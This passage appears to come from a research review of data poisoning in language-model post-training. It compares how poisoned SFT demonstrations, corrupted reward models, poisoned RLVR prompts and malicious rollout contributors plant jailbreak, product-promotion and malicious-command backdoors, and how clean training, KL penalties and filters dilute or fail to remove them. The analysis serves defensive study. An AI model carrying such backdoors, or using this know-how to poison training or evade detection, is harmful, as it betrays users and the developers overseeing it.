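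The other reading is that the attack works with clean SFT data as long as the starting model sometimes complies with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr trained their SFT models on replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred, some of which are unsafe. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of firm refusals. After clean SFT on those refusals, a model may comply so rarely that a poisoned reward model has almost no harmful replies to reward. Poisoned demonstrations would then help the attack by making compliant replies more common, and weak safety training could do the same.

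The results of Baumgärtner and colleagues favour this second reading, because their attacks always succeeded when the SFT model already produced the mention the attacker wanted often enough. But they did not study jailbreaks, and their SFT data was always poisoned.

Other differences could also explain the conflict. Sanderson and colleagues report no results for reward-model poisoning alone at doses above 5 percent, so they may have missed an effect that appears at a slightly higher dose. They also used an ordinary phrase as the trigger, while Rando and Tramèr mostly used a conspicuous string. In *PoisonBench*, a similar change of trigger made one DPO attack far less effective.

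An experiment to decide between the two readings would fine-tune one base model on either clean or poisoned SFT data, then run PPO with either a clean or a poisoned reward model, testing all four combinations. It would keep the trigger, PPO settings and test requests the same throughout, and raise the poisoned share of preference pairs from about 2 to 10 percent. It would also need two versions of the SFT data, one with many firm refusals and one without. Before PPO, the researchers would sample several hundred answers to each triggered request and record how often the model complied.

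If the attack needs poisoned demonstrations, it should fail with clean SFT data in both versions. If the attack needs only a model that sometimes complies, it should succeed with clean SFT data in the version without firm refusals, and its success should rise with the compliance rate measured before PPO. Both groups have published their code, and the models are small enough for several runs near the threshold.

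### What clean training removes

Demonstrations are still the easiest data to poison if one measures the effect immediately after SFT. Whether that advantage lasts depends on what the attacker wants. Sanderson and colleagues planted a jailbreak, and clean preference training on harmlessness data worked directly against the jailbreak, even though the trigger never appeared in that data.

Other behaviours can survive the same kind of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) planted four behaviours by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then applied clean SFT and DPO that included Anthropic's preference data. Three behaviours persisted: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The jailbreak did not persist. However, a 7-billion-parameter model still gave an incoherent answer to a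 harmful request containing the trigger, so the poison had left some trace.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a software agent download and run an attacker's program. A 4-billion-parameter model got 32 attempts at each triggered task, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. The success rate was 92.0 percent after clean SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO on Anthropic's safety data and 92.7 percent after GRPO on command-line tasks. Preferences about harmful conversations did little to train the model out of issuing the command. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor, but a monitor that blocks commands for running downloaded programs could stop it.

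Both of these studies poisoned pretraining data, and a backdoor planted during SFT might be less durable. But *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present. That behaviour survived PPO with a reward model for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

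Reinforcement learning on tasks can also leave SFT backdoors in place. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the developer trained a poisoned customer-service agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. The agent's task success rose from 35.4 to 44.6 percent, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.7 percent. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that a short GRPO run restored the ability coding agents had lost during poisoning but left the backdoor intact.

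Zhan and colleagues found that further SFT on clean data weakened a backdoor in coding agents more than reinforcement learning did. SFT reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 20 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7 percent on a 30-billion-parameter one. After subsequent reinforcement learning with GRPO, the rates were 20 and 8 percent. However, an attacker who controlled the model's weights could prepare the 7-billion-parameter model so that the rate was still 76 percent after both stages.

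In the lender example, clean preference training might therefore not remove the bias the poisoned demonstrations taught. Annotators have no reason to mark down a clear, correct answer about loans for naming a particular company unless they notice how often that company comes up. Counting how often each lender is named in loan answers before and after preference training would show whether the bias survived.

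## Why does on-policy reinforcement dilute poison?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a poisoned response affects the model even if the model would never have written it, whereas in on-policy reinforcement a corrupted grader can reward only responses the policy has produced. A model with just two possible responses can show how large this difference can be.

### Two possible responses

Suppose the policy responds to a triggered prompt by giving the response the attacker wants with probability $p$ and an ordinary response with probability $1-p$. A single number $z$, the logit, determines this probability through $p = \sigma(z)$. Each training step changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of the training objective with respect to $z$.

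SFT on the poisoned response maximises $\log p$, so the push is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p$$

Reinforcement maximises the expected reward. If the grader scores the attacker's response higher by $\Delta$, the push is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[\,p\,r_{\text{poison}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{ordinary}}\big] = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because the average runs over the policy's own rollouts, and only a share $p$ of them contain the attacker's response. With a reward gap of 1, reinforcement pushes about 10,000 times more weakly than SFT when $p = 0.0001$, and 20 times more weakly when $p = 0.05$.

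| | Starts at 0.01% | Starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Push from SFT | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Push from reinforcement, reward gap of 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0475 |
| Time for SFT to reach 50% | 10 | 4 |
| Time for reinforcement to reach 50% | 10,000 | 25 |
| Expected appearances in 16,000 rollouts | 1.6 | 800 |
| Final probability with a KL penalty, gap/β = 5 | 1.5% | 89% |

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, assuming small steps and no KL penalty. The probability starts at 0.01 percent, and most of its rise comes at the very end. Halfway through, it has only doubled to 0.02 percent, so a developer who tests the policy then would probably find nothing.

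*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the expected push from a prompt is small whenever the rewards for the policy's responses to it vary little, even if all the responses are poor. In a simplified linear model, reinforcement takes time of at least order $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, while SFT takes time of order $\ln(1/s)$. For $p = 0.0001$ and rewards of 0 and 1, $s$ is 0.01 and $1/s^2$ is 10,000, which matches the table.

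The result also applies to PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't remove the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues also tested small classification models, where they could calculate the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Reinforcement still stalled when the starting model gave the right answer almost no probability, while SFT learned it quickly. The weak push toward a rare response can therefore stall learning even without sampling error.

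Raising the learning rate or sampling more randomly did not help on the text tasks tested, but a little SFT did. On a question-answering task, reinforcement alone reached a reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 after an initial SFT stage. For some datasets, reinforcement after SFT on 1 percent of the examples reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after full SFT. A few poisoned demonstrations could give an attacker a similar head start.

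### The same difference as a weight

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the SFT update as if the model had sampled its own responses. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and each match is weighted by one divided by its probability under the model. In the two-response model, this weight turns $p(1-p)$ back into $1-p$, so SFT exactly offsets the rarity of the demonstrated response.

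Wu and colleagues argue that such weights make updates too large when the demonstrated response is unlikely. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) objects that the weight and the probability of sampling the response cancel out, so the push on the logits is bounded. The two-response model supports the objection, since $1-p$ never exceeds 1. SFT's push on a rare response is large only compared with reinforcement's.

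As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. This restores the factor of $p$, so it should also slow the learning of poisoned text to which the model assigns low probability. Their main tests were on mathematics, where the change raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT. A defender would need to test the method separately on poisoned demonstrations, and would have to accept that it also slows the learning of legitimate text that is new to the model.

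### Does the response turn up?

Suppose reinforcement uses 2,000 triggered prompts with eight rollouts each. A response with probability 0.0001 will appear about 1.6 times on average in those 16,000 rollouts, and it has a one-in-five chance of not appearing at all. A response with probability 0.05 will appear about 800 times.

With GRPO, if the response has a probability of 0.0001, only one or two of the 2,000 groups would contain it, compared with about 670 at a probability of 0.05. In the rarer case, most groups would have equal rewards and contribute nothing to the update, a problem that *LatentRevise* (2026) also describes for hard reasoning questions.

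GRPO gives rare successes extra weight. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with large groups it approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success probability $p$. For small $p$ and groups of $M$ rollouts, the paper's formula gives a push of about $p\sqrt{M-1}$ towards the rare success. With groups of eight and $p = 0.0001$, this is still about 3,800 times weaker than the push from SFT.

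A developer could instead keep sampling until a rewarded response appears and train only on that response. Davis and Recht show that this maximises $\log p$, which gives the same update as SFT. But each success then takes about 10,000 samples, so the developer avoids small updates only by sampling much more. They conclude that no policy-gradient method can get around the problem if the model never generates a rewarded response.

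Real models have far more than two possible responses, so for reinforcement $p$ is the combined probability of every response that shows the wanted behaviour. Reinforcement therefore finds a backdoor more easily when many different answers count than when only an exact text does. SFT trains the model to predict each token of a demonstration from the demonstrated tokens before it, so it can teach the model how to continue a compliant answer even if the model would always have opened with a refusal. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes the general point that reinforcement changes behaviour in situations the current model reaches, while SFT can impose openings that the model never reaches by itself.

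In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), reinforcement from automatic checkers mainly changed how often models used response openings already available to them. Training on mathematics raised the average success rate on instructions with formal constraints, but repeated sampling found a success on fewer prompts. Clean reinforcement could likewise make a poisoned behaviour too rare for a corrupted grader to reward later.

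*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports results that seem to contradict the two-response model. It followed 3,795 problems on which a policy failed all of its first eight attempts. During training, the policy solved about 65 percent of them at least once, and a cumulative measure of its average accuracy on them reached about 49 percent.

A response with a probability of 0.05 will be missing from eight attempts two times out of three, so eight failures do not show that success was very rare. But practice on other problems probably helped too. The two-response model leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately. Poison could benefit in the same way if training rewarded similar responses to prompts without the trigger. For a jailbreak backdoor, training rewards the opposite, because a refusal earns the higher score whenever the trigger is missing.

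### How far the KL penalty lets the policy move

With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the attacker's response by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp(\Delta/\beta)$$

Here $p_0$ is the response's probability under the reference model and $p^*$ is its probability under the best policy. If the reward gap is five times $\beta$, the factor is about 148. This raises the probability of a response that starts at 0.01 percent to 1.5 percent, and one that starts at 5 percent to 89 percent.

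This limit depends heavily on $\beta$. Sanderson and colleagues used 0.3 for PPO, so a ratio of 5 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.5. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same gap would give a ratio of 15, and the best policy would produce the attacker's response more than 99 percent of the time, even if the initial rate was 0.01 percent. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, however rare it was at first.

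The penalty was probably not the main obstacle in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. In one of their runs, a clean reward model scored answers without the trigger about 6 points higher on average than answers with it. If a poisoned reward model had scored harmful answers about 3 points higher than harmless ones, the ratio of the reward gap to the penalty coefficient would have been 10, and the best policy would have raised the share of harmful answers from 0.01 percent to about 69 percent. PPO could still fail to reach that policy because the initial push toward harmful answers is so weak. This estimate is rough because Sanderson and colleagues report scores from the clean reward model, not the gaps in the poisoned ones.

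### How clean reinforcement suppresses a backdoor

The same equations describe the removal of a backdoor. Suppose poisoned demonstrations have made the model comply with 90 percent of triggered requests, and a clean grader scores compliance one point lower than refusal. The push is now $-p(1-p)$. It starts at −0.09, strengthens to −0.25 as compliance falls to 50 percent, and then weakens. The policy keeps producing the unwanted behaviour, so the grader can penalise it many times.

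Compliance takes about 120 of the table's time units to fall from 90 to 1 percent, and a further 9,900 to fall from 1 to 0.01 percent. Reinforcement is therefore slow to erase the last traces of a behaviour, for the same reason it is slow to introduce a rare one. Sanderson and colleagues used 250 test requests, which are too few to tell a compliance rate of 0.5 percent from zero. A developer would need thousands of samples to find out whether enough of the behaviour remains for a later grader to amplify.

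A KL penalty can also protect a backdoor, because it keeps the policy close to a reference model that may itself be poisoned. If the reward gap between refusing and complying is 5 times the KL coefficient, a clean grader would reduce compliance from 90 percent to about 6 percent, but if compliance started at 99 percent, it would only fall to about 40 percent. Using a reference model trained on separate, trusted demonstrations would avoid this problem.

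All of this assumes that triggered prompts appear during reinforcement. They did not appear in Sanderson and colleagues' clean runs, yet the backdoor almost disappeared. The training must have strengthened refusals in a way that carried over to triggered prompts, which the two-response model cannot explain. The trigger was an ordinary phrase, so requests with and without it looked much alike. A more unusual trigger might have kept the model from treating them alike.

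To dilute the poison, a clean grader also has to score the unwanted behaviour lower. If it scores only whether an agent finishes its task, and a hidden extra command does not affect the result, the gap $\Delta$ is zero and training does not discourage the command. This would explain why the poisoned customer-service agent in *Malice in Agentland* kept its backdoor through clean GRPO.

### Rare prompts, weak signals and noisy labels

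Researchers have also proposed that reinforcement might resist poison because the policy sees the trigger in only a small share of its prompts. When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes, the attack worked with a smaller share of poison, so more exposure does help the attacker. The two-response model would predict this for a rare response whose probability rises late.

But exposure to triggered prompts cannot explain most of the gap in effectiveness between poisoned demonstrations and poisoned preferences. With 4 percent poison, Rando and Tramèr's policies hardly changed after training on about 1,700 triggered prompts, while Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor with 90 demonstrations.

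Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack provides a better test. With 5 percent of the preference pairs poisoned, PPO used about 2,100 triggered prompts whether or not the SFT data was also poisoned, but the attack worked only when it was. The number of triggered prompts therefore doesn't explain the difference. The most obvious explanation is how often the model complied when PPO began.

A weakness of this test is that, with 2 percent of the refusal examples poisoned, the models already complied with over 90 percent of triggered requests before PPO. The poisoned reward model therefore only had to preserve the behaviour, not make a rare response common. The runs with 22 poisoned demonstrations are closer to the case where the response starts out rare. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, is also a problem for this account, because PPO removed its backdoor even with a poisoned reward model. Its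 reward model may have failed to learn the trigger, and scoring the same answers with and without the trigger would test this.

Another proposed reason is that the reward model passes on a weak version of the attacker's labels. Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model ranked 57.5 percent of triggered pairs wrongly with 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, and 71.8 percent with 5 percent poisoned. If every ranking had a margin of one point, the average reward gap would favour the attacker by 0.15 points in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

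Without a KL penalty, this would make the push about three times stronger, but the starting probability would matter much more. With a penalty, the reward gap is in an exponent, so the effect can be large. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting probability is 5 percent, the best policy would produce the attacker's response 19 percent of the time with the smaller gap and 80 percent of the time with the larger one. This may be why their policies changed suddenly while their reward models changed gradually. The growth in the reward models' margins would make the change even sharper.

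Rando and Tramèr did not vary the strength of the signal alone, because each increase in poison also added triggered prompts to PPO. The two-pass run came closest to doing so. Its reward model had learned from less poison, so a weaker signal could explain its weaker backdoor. Running PPO on the same prompts with reward models trained on different amounts of poison could separate the effect of signal strength from that of the number of triggered prompts.

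Rando and Tramèr also suggest, without testing it, that RLHF resists poison because it has to tolerate noisy labels from human annotators, who often disagree. Ordinary disagreement is spread across all prompts, so much of it averages out, whereas a poisoner's labels on triggered prompts all push the reward model in the same direction. The reward models were easily corrupted, so tolerance of noise did not protect reward model training.

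Label noise might still help by making reward gaps smaller. If three in four annotators prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1 points. If 95 percent prefer it, the best gap is about 2.9. Swapping the labels would reverse the gap but leave it just as small, because the swapped labels are as inconsistent as the originals. Label noise would then be one source of the weak signal, not a separate defence, and better annotation could make a corrupted reward model more dangerous, although it would also make false labels easier for a second annotator to spot.

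### Why on-policy training forgets less

Since 2025, several groups have studied the related question of why reinforcement damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many settings. At similar gains on the new task, GRPO left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. They used no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why the model stayed close to its starting point.

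Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions to find the cause. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own responses, and two learned from responses written elsewhere. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods moved the model less and preserved more of its abilities, whether or not they used wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the full-reward policy closest to the starting one.

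In the lender example, suppose that half of the model's answers to the loan question are wrong, 45 percent are right and name no lender, and 5 percent are right and name the attacker's lender. A clean checker rewards every right answer equally. The policy closest to the original model that earns full reward keeps the right answers in their original proportions, so it names the lender 10 percent of the time. If the original model had named the lender in only 0.01 percent of its answers, all of them right, the new policy would name it in 0.02 percent. Reinforcement with this checker would not make a rare recommendation common, but it also would not remove one that SFT had already planted.

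*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When trained on general-knowledge questions with SFT, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points on them but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs, and a simpler reinforcement algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates caused about as little forgetting.

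They then made SFT more like reinforcement. The model still forgot a lot when it trained on correct responses it had written before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote new responses at the start of each pass over the data. *TMS* (2026) likewise attributes the benefit to training data that keeps up with the changing model, and reproduces it without rewards.

These studies differ on how to predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, and some of their models that had moved further had forgotten less. In a simulation, they also found that reinforcement causes forgetting when the target behaviour is far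 from anything the model initially does.

Shenfeld and colleagues showed in the image experiment that SFT can cause less forgetting than reinforcement if its training labels are chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model. So the protection comes from the training data being close to what the model already produces, and reinforcement has it only because the model writes its own data. An attacker might be able to write demonstrations in the model's usual style without weakening the attack much, since only the few tokens that carry the poison need to be unusual.

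This research supports the view that on-policy training mainly adjusts behaviour the model already has, and that the KL penalty is not the main reason. The support is indirect, because the experiments measured the loss of useful abilities and contained no poison. They also give a reason to doubt that reinforcement generally removes poison. A backdoor planted during SFT is something the model has already learned, so a method that forgets less should preserve it better, unless the rewards discourage it. Consistent with this, further clean SFT weakened the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents more than reinforcement did.

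### What dilution should and should not prevent

If this account is right, dilution protects against behaviour the model almost never produces, but not against behaviour it already produces sometimes. The boundary between the two depends on the number of triggered rollouts, the reward gap, the KL penalty and the length of training. As a rough guide, an attack through the grader depends on luck if the whole run is expected to produce about one poisoned response, and has a good chance of working if it is expected to produce hundreds.

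A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how likely the unwanted response was at the start of training. But the policy has to generate that response many times before it becomes common, so the training logs will contain it with a high score. Rescoring a sample of the highest-scoring rollouts with an independent reward model could expose it early, while most of the policy's other answers still look normal.

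This account would greatly overstate the importance of a behaviour's starting probability if a poisoned grader could regularly make the behaviour common even when it never appeared in several thousand answers to triggered prompts, sampled before reinforcement. This would count as evidence only if no other training data encouraged the behaviour.

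## When does reinforcement learning amplify poison?

On-policy reinforcement learning can make an occasional behaviour frequent if some of the policy's rollouts already contain it and the grader scores them higher than the rest. An attacker who controls the grader could reward harmful answers. Guo and colleagues got a similar result with an uncompromised checker by changing only the prompts used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

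### A backdoor planted through the prompts

Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned items to datasets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks. The checker still rewarded only correct answers, but on the poisoned items the model had to comply with a harmful request to earn the reward. The datasets contained no harmful responses for the model to imitate.

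They trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and five passes over the data. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for three of the models on standard sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before RLVR | Clean RLVR, maths | Poisoned RLVR, maths | Poisoned RLVR, science | Poisoned RLVR, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 74.9 |
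| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 76.3 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models in the table scored at most half a point lower on safety tests than models trained on clean data. They also did about as well on the tasks.

According to the paper's abstract, the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73 percent, but this is not a rise in percentage points. Across all five models and three tasks, the success rate rose by an average of 55 percentage points, from 14 percent before any training to 69 percent after poisoned training.

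These success rates are higher than the share of individual answers that were harmful, because Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If every request were equally likely to produce a harmful answer, a success rate of 69 percent would mean that about 14 percent of individual answers were harmful, up from about 2 percent. The real averages are probably higher, because some requests are more likely than others to produce harmful answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Guo and colleagues report that a mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

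The trigger also works slightly as a jailbreak before any poisoning. The starting figure of 13.9 percent for this Qwen model matches its average on the three benchmarks without the trigger. With the trigger, the unpoisoned model averaged 23.5 percent and a poisoned one 65.2 percent. By this comparison, training accounts for about 42 points of the rise.

As with poisoned demonstrations, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned items and hardly at all on their share of the data. The training procedure may explain this, since with five passes and eight rollouts per prompt, 200 poisoned items produce 8,000 poisoned rollouts regardless of the dataset's size. As in SFT, clean items without the trigger do little to undo their effect.

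Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is a long set of instructions, which is much easier to detect than the short triggers used in SFT. They also consider the method impractical at present for goals other than jailbreaks. A developer could find this poison by searching for long passages that recur across prompts, or by running an ordinary content filter over the prompts and the highest-scoring rollouts. Watching the training averages would not have revealed it, because overall reward and the variety of the policy's outputs looked normal. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and no other group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026.

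### How a rare success takes over

GRPO gives a rare success a large weight. Suppose the policy refuses a harmful request in seven of eight rollouts and complies in one, and only the compliant rollout earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the compliant rollout gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

Each refusal gets about −0.38. More generally, if a share $q$ of the rollouts succeeds, the advantages are

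$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

When four of the eight rollouts comply, each compliant one gets +1 and each refusal gets −1. When seven comply, the one refusal gets −2.65. Training therefore favours compliant answers at first, while they are rare, and later penalises refusals once those have become rare.

None of this happens in a group where every rollout refuses, so the policy has to comply sometimes for the effect to start. If it complies 3 percent of the time, about 48 of the 1,600 answers in the first pass over 200 poisoned prompts will comply, spread over about 43 groups. Training on those groups makes compliance more likely, so more groups contain a compliant answer on the next pass.

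Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models sometimes comply with harmful requests. The more answers they sampled from each model, the more often at least one was harmful. They describe the harmful behaviour as suppressed into the "long tail" of the model's outputs, where training can still reinforce it. They chose their poisoned items by testing candidates on other open models. When they skipped the check that a candidate could produce a rewarded harmful answer, success on one benchmark fell from 64.5 to 32.8 percent, not far above the unpoisoned model's 23.0 percent. When they kept that check but no longer favoured items with highly variable results, success fell to 47.8 percent. Both results fit the formula, since GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt on which every rollout earns the same reward.

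An update can be unreliable even when the advantage is large. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, GRPO estimates what made them succeed from very few samples, often just one. The update then also reinforces whatever else those samples happened to contain. But features that vary between successful answers should tend to cancel out, while compliance, which all of them share, should tend to accumulate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) discusses the coherent-gradients hypothesis, which holds that examples whose updates agree reinforce each other in this way.

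The same account helps explain why 200 prompts were enough here, while Rando and Tramèr's attack failed with about 1,700 poisoned preference pairs. Their reward model passed on only a weak signal, whereas an automatic checker gives the full reward every time the policy meets its condition. Guo and colleagues also trained for five passes instead of one, and the objective in their paper has no KL penalty. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

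On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, the attack succeeded 84.2 percent of the time after mathematics training and 79.6 percent after code training. The success rate rose slightly with the length of the reasoning, from 83.0 percent for the shortest answers to 87.0 percent for the longest. Guo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, but the causation could run the other way, because complying with a request takes more text than refusing it.

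### RLVR against SFT and RLHF

Guo and colleagues also planted jailbreak backdoors through SFT and RLHF. SFT needed the least poison and roughly matched RLVR with about 50 examples. RLHF was the hardest to poison and had the lowest success rates, even though the researchers poisoned 5 percent of the preference pairs for the reward model and reused the triggered prompts for PPO.

The table compares SFT and RLVR on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The "other harmful tasks" are requests to write malicious code or to take harmful actions as an agent, both of which are outside the training distribution. All figures are percentages.

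| Training | Attack success, similar requests | Attack success, other harmful tasks | Safety score without the trigger | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.7 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| SFT, 50 poisoned examples | 67.4 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 44.5 |
| SFT, 100 | 76.6 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 200 | 78.8 | 38.9 | 25.5 | 42.7 |
| RLVR, 200 poisoned prompts | 68.9 | 81.9 | 32.1 | 45.5 |

With 200 items each, the SFT backdoor worked slightly better on requests like those in training, but the RLVR backdoor carried over to new kinds of task more than twice as often. RLVR also did much less damage to general ability and to safety without the trigger. Guo and colleagues say this is because SFT memorises specific prompt-response pairs, while RLVR finds and strengthens many different harmful behaviours the model already has.

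The experiment cannot show that this explanation is right, because the two attacks used different triggers. The SFT trigger was a single invented word that had no meaning to the model before training. The RLVR trigger was a set of instructions that the model could already follow, and it made the model more likely to comply even before training. The RLVR trigger might carry over to new tasks just as well if the attacker planted it through SFT. Training a model on demonstrations that use this trigger would show whether it does.

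The damage from SFT may also be smaller in practice. For this comparison, Guo and colleagues trained on the poisoned data alone and used a learning rate for SFT that was 200 times the one for RLVR. A real developer would mix in thousands of ordinary examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found that models trained on at least as much clean data as poison seldom misbehaved without the trigger.

The choice of trigger may also have affected how well defences worked. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a reference model as it writes, and replaces tokens to which only the suspect model assigns a high probability. It cut the success rate of the SFT backdoor with 200 examples to 28.5 percent, but that of the RLVR backdoor only to 57.0 percent. CROW fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples to make its internal activations more consistent from layer to layer. It left the success rate at 23.5 percent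 for the SFT backdoor and 61.0 percent for the RLVR backdoor. A defence tested on SFT backdoors may therefore fail to remove one planted through RLVR.

### When strangers supply the rollouts

Guo and colleagues' policy learned only from its own answers. Some projects instead split rollout generation among computers that different people own. Each participant, or node, answers some of the prompts, exchanges answers with the other nodes, and then updates its own copy of the model with GRPO. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies what a dishonest participant can do in such a system.

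Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and four nodes, one of which was malicious. The malicious node submitted answers that earned the full reward but also contained unwanted content. Within 40 updates, the honest nodes' models inserted an arbitrary phrase into almost all of their answers. In other runs, they learned a false piece of arithmetic, with a success rate of about 90 percent, or loaded the attacker's software library in over half of their programs. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of their answers. The attacks also worked on a 3-billion-parameter model, though most took longer.

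This happens because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the attacker answers the loan question with the correct repayment, £231.99, and also recommends the attacker's lender. If 3 of the 12 answers in a group come from the attacker and only those are right, each of them gets an advantage of +1.73. Training then makes the lender's name more likely along with the correct figure. If 6 of the 9 honest answers are also right, the advantage falls to about +0.58, and if all 12 are right, it is zero. Blagoev and colleagues also calculate that the attack weakens as the honest answers improve.

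The attacker's total influence on a group depends on how many answers they submit as well as on the advantage of each. If only the poisoned answers succeed, and they make up a share $q$ of the group, the combined effect is proportional to

$$q\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

This is greatest when half of the answers are poisoned, and it is still at 80 percent of its maximum when one-fifth are. In the experiments, the attack failed at very low participation when all nodes answered the same prompts. Low participation made little difference when each node answered its own prompts, because the attacker then controlled whole groups of answers.

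These attacks avoid the protection that on-policy learning normally provides, because the attacker supplies the text and training treats it as the model's own output. This is close to SFT on the attacker's answers, weighted by advantage. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.1 did little to prevent it.

Checking where the rollouts come from works better. If all nodes hold the same model, each can reject any answer containing a token that is not among the model's 50 most likely. This stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious library, but not the false arithmetic or the longer answers, which the model could plausibly have written itself. Using a separate 14-billion-parameter model as a judge also stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic. But the judge rejected about a quarter of the good solutions in one test, and it did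 not stop the longer answers, for which Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit.

### Is GRPO robust by construction?

Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO essentially robust to poisoning "by construction", but this claim does not conflict with either of these studies. It covers only poisoned preference labels, which GRPO with an automatic checker does not use. Sanderson and colleagues also assume that the developer generates all the rollouts on trusted computers, and they explicitly exclude the attack by Blagoev and colleagues for that reason.

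The claim is correct within those limits, but that doesn't mean RLVR is robust in general. A developer may still take prompts, reference answers or rollouts from outsiders. Guo and colleagues corrupted prompts, and Blagoev and colleagues corrupted rollouts. Other researchers have studied wrong reference answers, mostly as accidental errors.

A wrong reference answer can mislead the policy only if some rollout gives that same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such an answer "active" and one that the policy cannot produce "inactive". Formally, an inactive answer has zero probability. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so in practice the term means an answer too rare to appear among the rollouts. If the reference answer is inactive, every rollout earns zero reward and the policy learns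 nothing from the prompt.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. Before training, it averaged 24.8 percent on six tests. After training with 10 percent of the reference answers wrong, it averaged 44.5 percent if the wrong answers were inactive and 38.2 percent if they were active. With 90 percent wrong, active errors left the model worse than before training, at 21.7 percent. With the same share of inactive errors, it still improved a good deal, to 36.2 percent, from about 80 correctly labeled problems. At error rates between 10 and 90 percent, the two kinds of error had more similar effects on mathematics.

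A real attacker would struggle to do this much damage. To keep the wrong answers active, Yang and colleagues replaced the correct answers during training with errors the policy had just made. Someone who edits a dataset in advance would have to guess what those errors will be, although an insider with access to the training system would not.

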